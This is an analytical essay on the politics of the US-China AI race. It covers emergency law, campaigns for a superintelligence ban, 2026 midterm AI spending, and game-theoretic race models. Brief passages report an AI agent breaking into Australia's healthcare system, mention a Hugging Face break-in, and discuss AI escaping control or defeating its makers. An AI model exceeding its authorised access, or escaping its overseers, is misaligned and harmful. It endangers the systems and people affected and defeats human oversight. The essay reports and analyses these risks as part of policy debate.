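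Trump invoked the race most directly in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," he wrote (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Securitisation usually allows a government to impose burdens that people would otherwise refuse. In this case, the main exceptional measure is to spare AI companies from rules, which the companies already want. Some of these rules have little to do with national survival. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that regulating its use of copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

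Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found that neither China's public statements nor the known evidence on its investment supported it. He and Cave had warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that both a real race and talk of one could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

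Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, and Rendall and his co-authors cite a news report from October 2025 that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. American conduct also fits poorly with the idea of a race for survival. The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and a country that believed it was in such a race would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware.

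### What the Manhattan Project can teach

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. By the end of 1945 it had cost about two billion dollars, a little under 1% of one year's US GDP. Annual spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Most didn't know what they were making, because the Army told each group only what it needed for its own task. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

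By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land first and warned that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race. A panel of four senior physicists answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. It had to pass through the Army and did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. After the war the scientists could campaign openly, and they helped to win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, but not international control.

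This history supports the commission's claim that a determined state can turn an uncertain idea into a working technology within a few years, at a bearable cost. It is less reassuring about racing a rival. The project was meant to beat a rival who turned out not to be close, and continued after its leaders knew this. Secrecy prevented the dissenting scientists from appealing to the public, but it did not keep out Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American lead in AI would be just as hard to protect, because as of 2025, when they wrote, AI companies could not prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models.

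The comparison also fails in other ways. The Army was building a weapon for a single customer, whereas AI companies sell a general-purpose product to the whole economy and were building it long before any government asked them to. The physicists could also use calculations to check one of their worst fears in advance. When they considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said he would sooner accept Nazi slavery than take a chance on ending mankind, as Katzke and Futerman recount. Calculations then showed that the fire would not spread, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

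Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the nuclear parallel because AI is not itself a weapon and only supports or automates decisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, that seems too narrow a description of AI. Their other argument has held up better. They show that engineers developed strict limits on risk during the nuclear arms race, so a race with China is no excuse for doing without them. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the decade, comes to more than one in 100 per year, over a hundred times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and West would not make this comparison, since they regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think companies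 invoke both it and the race to take decisions about acceptable risk away from the public.

### Sanders's emergency and the law

On 2 December 2026 Senator Sanders called for mobilisation against AI itself, telling the Senate that it was a "national emergency" and a threat to "the very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Amodei had just announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Sanders's speech had all the elements that securitisation theory expects of a warning. The referent object was humanity, the point of no return was AI escaping human control, and the way out was his bill to ban superintelligence. A year earlier he had focused mainly on billionaires and work, asking what people would do "when people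 have no jobs", as Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists the incidents Sanders cited, including disruptions to air travel, banking and email, a failure of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency, and a break-in by an OpenAI agent at Australia's healthcare system. The newspaper gives no evidence that AI caused the outages, so they are weaker support for his case than the break-in.

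Sanders also compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose products injure children and to a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Unlike the word "emergency", these comparisons involve only ordinary law. A health inspector can close a restaurant without exceptional powers or any suggestion that the nation is in danger. A senator who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still agree that AI should face the same kind of inspection as food. The restaurant comparison does not support a permanent ban, though, because a restaurant can reopen once it is clean.

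Bernie Sanders's declaration that AI is a national emergency had no legal effect. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency, and he has to name the laws whose emergency powers he will use. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes Sanders asking Congress to act, but it describes the speech as an appeal to Trump, perhaps because Sanders said "Mr. President", which is how senators address whoever is presiding over the chamber.

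Declaring a national emergency would let the president use only powers that Congress has already written into more than a hundred laws, none of them designed to stop the training of an AI model. The most widely used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, and lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop American investment in Chinese AI companies, but probably not to close a laboratory in San Francisco that deals only with Americans. He might try anyway, and the company would probably sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

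An emergency declaration also could not create the agency that Sanders wants or make developing superintelligence a crime. Congress would have to pass a law, which it can do without an emergency. Some weaker measures do not need an emergency either. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

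American presidents have declared emergencies that concern AI, but to help the United States in the race. In August 2023 Biden declared one over rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, so that he could restrict American investment there. In January 2025 Trump declared an energy emergency to speed up power production, partly to supply the electricity that new technology would need. This is a problem for campaigners who want an official emergency over AI, because the president would decide how to use the new powers, and the current one wants to build faster. Emergency powers can also remain in force after the emergency ends. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a similar doubt in *Existential security*, their response to Sears, where they ask whether security policy in humanity's name would protect people or extend the reach of power.

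Even without new powers, the word "emergency" could influence what Congress spends its time on. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* raises the familiar worry that talk of extinction will crowd out attention to present harms, but Bernie Sanders also spoke about jobs, privacy and children. The race with other countries is a more immediate obstacle for him. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that a ban in the United States alone might help competitors overseas.

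### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing by accepting its premises. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. An American project would then threaten China's survival, because it could make China's nuclear deterrent useless. China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not find out about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But the premises already assume that China understands the stakes, and China would probably find out about the project, since data centres of the necessary size are easy to see from space. If China expected to win, the United States might lose.

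If the United States got past this danger, it would still have to control what it had built. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat its makers. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which is also when it would be hardest to control. If control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so a race to protect democracy could end in a coup.

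Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that winning may be worth less than advocates of racing think. A country only slightly behind could still defend itself, steal the leader's models or sabotage the leader's data centres. They also note that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

Both papers use game theory to show how these dangers change a government's choice. The table uses illustrative numbers for the value of each outcome to one of two countries.

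| Outcome for one country | Race advocates' view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised view | Katzke and Futerman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects the other to do so. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other country also holds back is greater than one in nine. A treaty with quite imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

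Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers favour restraint less than they suggest. A country that races alone scores 3, the same as when both hold back. It loses nothing by racing if the other country holds back, and it gains a point if the other country races, so with any doubt about the other country, it should race. Their case for restraint also depends on their claim that a country can influence what its rival does. If the United States holds back, China has less reason to fear losing and is less likely to race, and agreements with inspections and penalties can strengthen this effect. If the United States races, it may push China into the competition it feared.

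*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to this paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to Rendall's paper with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so these works are not fully independent of one another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, because it could detect and crush any opposition. Democracies have recovered from most of their mistakes, but in his view they could not recover from letting this happen. American law would not restrain Chinese companies, and the United States might learn too late that China had broken an agreement. Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead helps safety,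 because a country a year ahead can spend some of that year on alignment, while one level with its rival cannot slow down at all. On this argument, even someone who fears losing control of AI more than they fear China has a reason to want the United States ahead.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a great deal to go well. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then force Beijing to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Trump's own words support their doubt, because he says the United States is "leading China, and all others" but cites that lead as a reason to continue, not as an opportunity to improve safety. Race rhetoric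 makes this attitude hard to change, because any country that slows down appears to be giving up.

These replies weaken the argument for racing more than the fear behind it. If China were secretly close to superintelligence, American restraint would not stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, which is reasonable on the public evidence about China, but a government that misjudges its rival may not have time to correct the mistake.

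The argument against racing is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count only a contest with a finishing line as a race. A government could agree with all of them and still help its companies build better AI than China's every year. Nobody knows at what point such a system would become superintelligent, so companies could reach superintelligence through ordinary competition without any government deciding to race for it.

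## Campaigns that turn concern into political pressure

A government that does not want to slow AI down may still do so if enough legislators, donors and voters insist. Campaigners have tried to create this pressure by briefing politicians, demonstrating, blocking office doors, collecting signatures and, in 2026, spending tens of millions of dollars on elections. Their results are hard to judge, partly because most of the figures come from the campaigners themselves.

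### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, runs its lobbying like a sales department. Staff brief lawmakers, ask them to sign a campaign statement, and then encourage signatories to raise extinction in speeches and articles, keeping count at every step. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI had fewer than 15 employees in 2025 and that about half the British lawmakers it briefed signed, more than 110 in all. British lawmakers made 21 public declarations about extinction or superintelligence after a briefing, and the House of Lords held two debates. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of AI.

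Outsiders can confirm a signature or a debate, but not that a briefing led to it. The British statement also falls short of what ControlAI wants. Although it warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, it calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which many opponents of a ban could accept.

In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law against the government's wishes. Still, few groups of ControlAI's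 size get a draft law before Parliament within three years of their founding.

Miotti and colleagues now want $50 million a year. About $16 million would buy advertising, which they estimate would raise ControlAI's reach in the United States tenfold, to about two billion views. Around 18 advocates could brief every member of Congress within three to six months, and other staff would repeat the British campaign in the rest of the G7. They put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with this budget and 30% with $500 million, and say these numbers are mostly gut feeling. The 10% depends on six conditions. One is that the issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries. Another is that China joins the ban or that the countries behind it can deter China from building superintelligence. If the six conditions were independent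 and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 68% to give 10% overall, which seems too high for the condition on China.

ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2% of them contact their lawmakers when it asks. If the list grew to two million, as ControlAI plans, and the same share responded, one appeal would produce about 40,000 messages. Spread evenly, that is fewer than 100 for each member of the House of Representatives, so ControlAI would concentrate on a few states.

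### Protests and blockades

PauseAI relies on volunteers and campaigns for a pause in AI development until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software firm, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. A handful of people attended its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it held protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Its clearest political result came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter it had organised accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to publish safety information. The letter was about disclosure, and no company has paused development because of PauseAI.

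Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. While some of them were on trial in November 2025, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event. This won the group publicity, but OpenAI continued its work as before.

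Research on other movements gives some idea of what protest can do. The effect of a demonstration is hard to measure because people demonstrate most where many already agree with them. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues studied the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. To isolate the effect of the rallies, they compared counties where rain kept people away with dry counties where rain had been equally likely. Each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 extra Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress from places with large rallies voted more conservatively afterwards.

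The Tea Party rallies had such a large effect because they left behind local groups that kept recruiting. PauseAI's chapters could also keep recruiting, on a smaller scale. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters, an opposition party eager for its votes and a sympathetic television network, none of which PauseAI has. A protest by thirty people may have no effect on votes.

Stop AI's blockades may also help or harm more moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied this kind of effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal-rights or climate group. Those who also read about a group using radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderate group more because it looked reasonable by comparison.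 Reading about a group with radical aims did not have this effect. If this holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but Yudkowsky's demand to shut down every large chip cluster will not do the same for Amodei's pacing.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the environmental charity Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the charity. The study had no comparison group, because everyone had seen the same news, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

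Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades, but most people have never heard of PauseAI. They may assume that a blockade is typical of people who worry about AI. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. Whether Stop AI helps the wider cause therefore depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart.

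### Violence and threats

The most serious scare came from within Stop AI. One of its leaders says Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared days later. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. By giving the warning, the members gave up some privacy and invited bad publicity, but they also distanced the group from any violence.

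There is good evidence that violence would harm the cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests in 1968, whose effect was again estimated using rainfall, moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's election. News coverage shifted from civil rights to crime and public order. Wasow studied riots in a racially divided country, and his findings may not apply to a lone attacker. But an attack on an AI laboratory would make it easy for its owners to talk about security instead of safety, and it would not stop their competitors.

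### Pledges and broad coalitions

Signing a statement takes less effort than other forms of campaigning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute counted more than 100,000 signatures before the end of the year. Because the statement names conditions for lifting the prohibition, people who want superintelligence eventually and people who never want it can both support it.

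The Center for AI Safety is collecting names for a newer pledge, which it plans to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and promotes the support of online video makers with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. That total measures their audience rather than the number of signatories, and it counts many people more than once because they subscribe to several of the channels. The video makers give very different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines cites the Hugging Face break-in, Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. A law against AI-generated misinformation might satisfy Hoyos without slowing frontier AI.

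Organisations sign declarations in their members' name. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has signatories as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!. ControlAI and PauseAI also signed. A teachers' union can raise the subject with members who would never attend a talk on alignment, and it already has access to politicians. So far the declaration has produced a nominal alliance and no legislation. The American Federation of Teachers also helps fund Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that opposes candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*.

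### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a mass campaign against a dangerous technology is the American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Inspectors would check compliance, so supporters did not have to trust Moscow, and neither country would have to give up its existing weapons. The idea spread through town meetings and churches. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

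The nuclear freeze campaign had more difficulty in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution was not binding, and opponents had added a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow in time. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. The campaign shrank, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group.

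That December, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, arguing that it forced Reagan to soften his language and return to negotiations, and that Western activists influenced Gorbachev's thinking. David Meyer is more doubtful. He argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians adopted a weak version of the freeze, and that the movement lost its force once they seemed to be dealing with the problem. Other historians credit Gorbachev, or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, which predated the movement. The treaty came four years after the movement's peak, which makes it hard to decide between these explanations.

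AI campaigners can learn from the simplicity of the nuclear freeze, which ordinary people could explain in a sentence and which would have bound both superpowers equally. But the superpowers had roughly equal arsenals, so a freeze would have left neither behind, whereas an AI freeze today would preserve an American lead. Chinese media have already described even pacing as an attempt to hold China back. The vote on the MX missile is also a warning, because many members of the House who supported the freeze in words then voted for the missile.

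### Joining forces with opponents of data centres

In November 2026, far more Americans voted on data centres than have ever joined a campaign about extinction, and the industry lost heavily. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) gives a lower count of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45. The counts may differ because the measures varied in kind. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

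In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a critic of the technology industry, describes a single movement of people angry at data centres, AI and the rich men who own them. Landes replies that the voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. He thinks the votes give lawmakers leverage over where companies build and how they are taxed, but do not amount to support for a ban on superintelligence.

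Miotti and colleagues go further and treat broad alliances as a danger. They cite the environmental movement, which in their view welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, although it would have reduced emissions. Their own staff may count a politician's declaration only if it mentions extinction, and they regard time spent on job loss as a failure. ControlAI nevertheless signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which suggests that it applies the rule to its own message but not to its choice of allies.

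Broadening a campaign risks blurring its demand, but a narrow group may never have enough votes to get a bill passed. Data centres differ from other side issues because frontier companies need them for training. If hundreds of towns refused them, development might slow even if nobody there cared about superintelligence. More likely, companies would build elsewhere. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion plan to expand its data centres in Malaysia.

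An alliance's success will depend on what its members insist on when legislators offer a compromise. A union could accept money for retraining, or a town could accept cheaper electricity, and campaigners against extinction would then have helped to pass a law that does nothing for their cause. They can reduce this risk by supporting joint bills only if they include limits on frontier AI, as the Sanders and Casar bill does. Casar himself combines the causes, saying after the election that Democrats must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

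### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

The AI industry has already fought laws much weaker than a ban, although Miotti and colleagues expect a ban to meet little organised opposition because hardly anyone wants to die. The industry works mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, supports stricter safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic and its staff.

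Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) links Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the second network, to three super PACs. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million early in the year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company does not allow its gifts to pay for election campaigns. However, a gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money. The best-funded campaign for AI safety therefore depends on a frontier company, and it seeks regulation rather than a ban. Miotti rejects even slowing the path to superintelligence, because he thinks it would do nothing about the threat.

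The table uses figures from Stan, Gage and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the election cycle (NDTV Profit) | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary (Stan) | more than $8.1 million against him | about $15 million for him |
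| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| General election record (Gage) | lost all three competitive races it entered | its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |

Other totals are lower. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its opponents, including Guardrails Alliance. She uses a database of federal election filings that Transformer updates every six hours, according to its *About This Tracker*. Federal filings leave out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, and filings for the last weeks of the campaign were not due until December. Claims about money raised need even more caution. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they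 had raised more than $140 million. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan, so much of the $140 million was probably pledges, some of which donors did not keep. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

Both sides spent more on the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan than on any other race. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. WYSU (2026) reports that advertisements against him claimed such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulation, since both leading candidates supported it. But the race made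 the industry more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of both networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that industry committees raise their success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which makes Leading the Future's 41 winners less impressive than they seem. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

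Campaigners for regulation have claimed the election as a victory, and Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But party affiliation explains the results at least as well as campaign spending does. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Public First's candidates mostly did well if they were Democrats and badly if they were Republicans. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, but most of them were Republicans. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would have to compare these candidates with others of the same party in similar seats. Voters' concern about AI was also not necessarily concern about catastrophe. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have been worried about their children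 or angry about a nearby data centre.

Helping a candidate win also does not give a group control over the candidate's positions. After Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, he backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another main beneficiary of its spending, wants federal guardrails. The same could happen to Public First, whose candidates have promised rules on chatbots and transparency but not a ban on superintelligence.

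The industry has a lasting advantage because it only needs to prevent legislation. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with fewer than 60 senators, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee after the election, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). If they are still there when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

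## Why those who see the danger keep racing

The head of an AI company can fear a catastrophe and still have good reason to race. If the company slows down alone, customers and researchers may move to its rivals, and the danger remains because the rivals carry on. Every company head can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem.

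The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of why people with a shared interest may fail to pursue it together in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many scholars had assumed that they would cooperate, but a benefit such as clean air reaches people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a project would benefit a thousand people equally, and every €10 they contribute produces benefits worth €50. The contributor gets back only five cents of that €50, so a selfish person gives nothing. Olson saw two main solutions. A state can force people to pay, as it does with taxes, or an organisation can reserve some benefits for contributors, as when a trade union insures only its members.

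Small groups are more likely to act together, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who hasn't contributed. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so they should find it easier to organise than millions of worried citizens. They can use this advantage to agree on restraint or to lobby against regulation. Which they choose depends partly on what each would gain by racing while the others hold back.

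### When trust is enough and when it takes penalties

In this game, two companies each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them in two versions of the game, which differ only in the value of racing while the other company restrains itself.

| Outcome for one company | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |
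|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a company in the trust game believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A company that is 60% confident that its rival will hold back does better by racing (2.6 against 2.4), while one that is 70% confident does better by holding back (2.8 against 2.7). Both companies may want mutual restraint and still race because neither is confident enough in the other. Inspections or open communication could solve this problem without changing what the companies stand to gain.

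If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so assurances are no longer enough. An authority could instead penalise any company that races. A penalty of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust game, in which restraint is better if *p* is greater than 1/2. With a penalty above 2, restraint is better whatever the other company does. If the authority catches only half of the offenders, it has to double these penalties to have the same effect.

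The companies could also punish a rival for racing, but the most obvious way is to start racing too, which adds to the danger. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests letting cooperators punish defectors while continuing to cooperate. Fines do this, and so do treaties that restrict trade with non-member countries.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with advocates of racing about which of these games fits AI. The answer depends on how much damage a player expects from a race. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by letting the damage from a race exceed the benefits of winning it, and they calculate how great the damage must be before a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

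### More rivals and more information

Companies can also choose how much care to take while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

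A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, a small cut in safety has two effects. It raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level *s* times the enmity *e*. But it also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that safety level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4.

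Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to the same values of enmity and *μ*.

| What each team knows about capabilities | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually mean more risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting safety. But more competitors can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

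The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader whose capability exceeds the next team's by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Among five teams that know nothing about capability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams.

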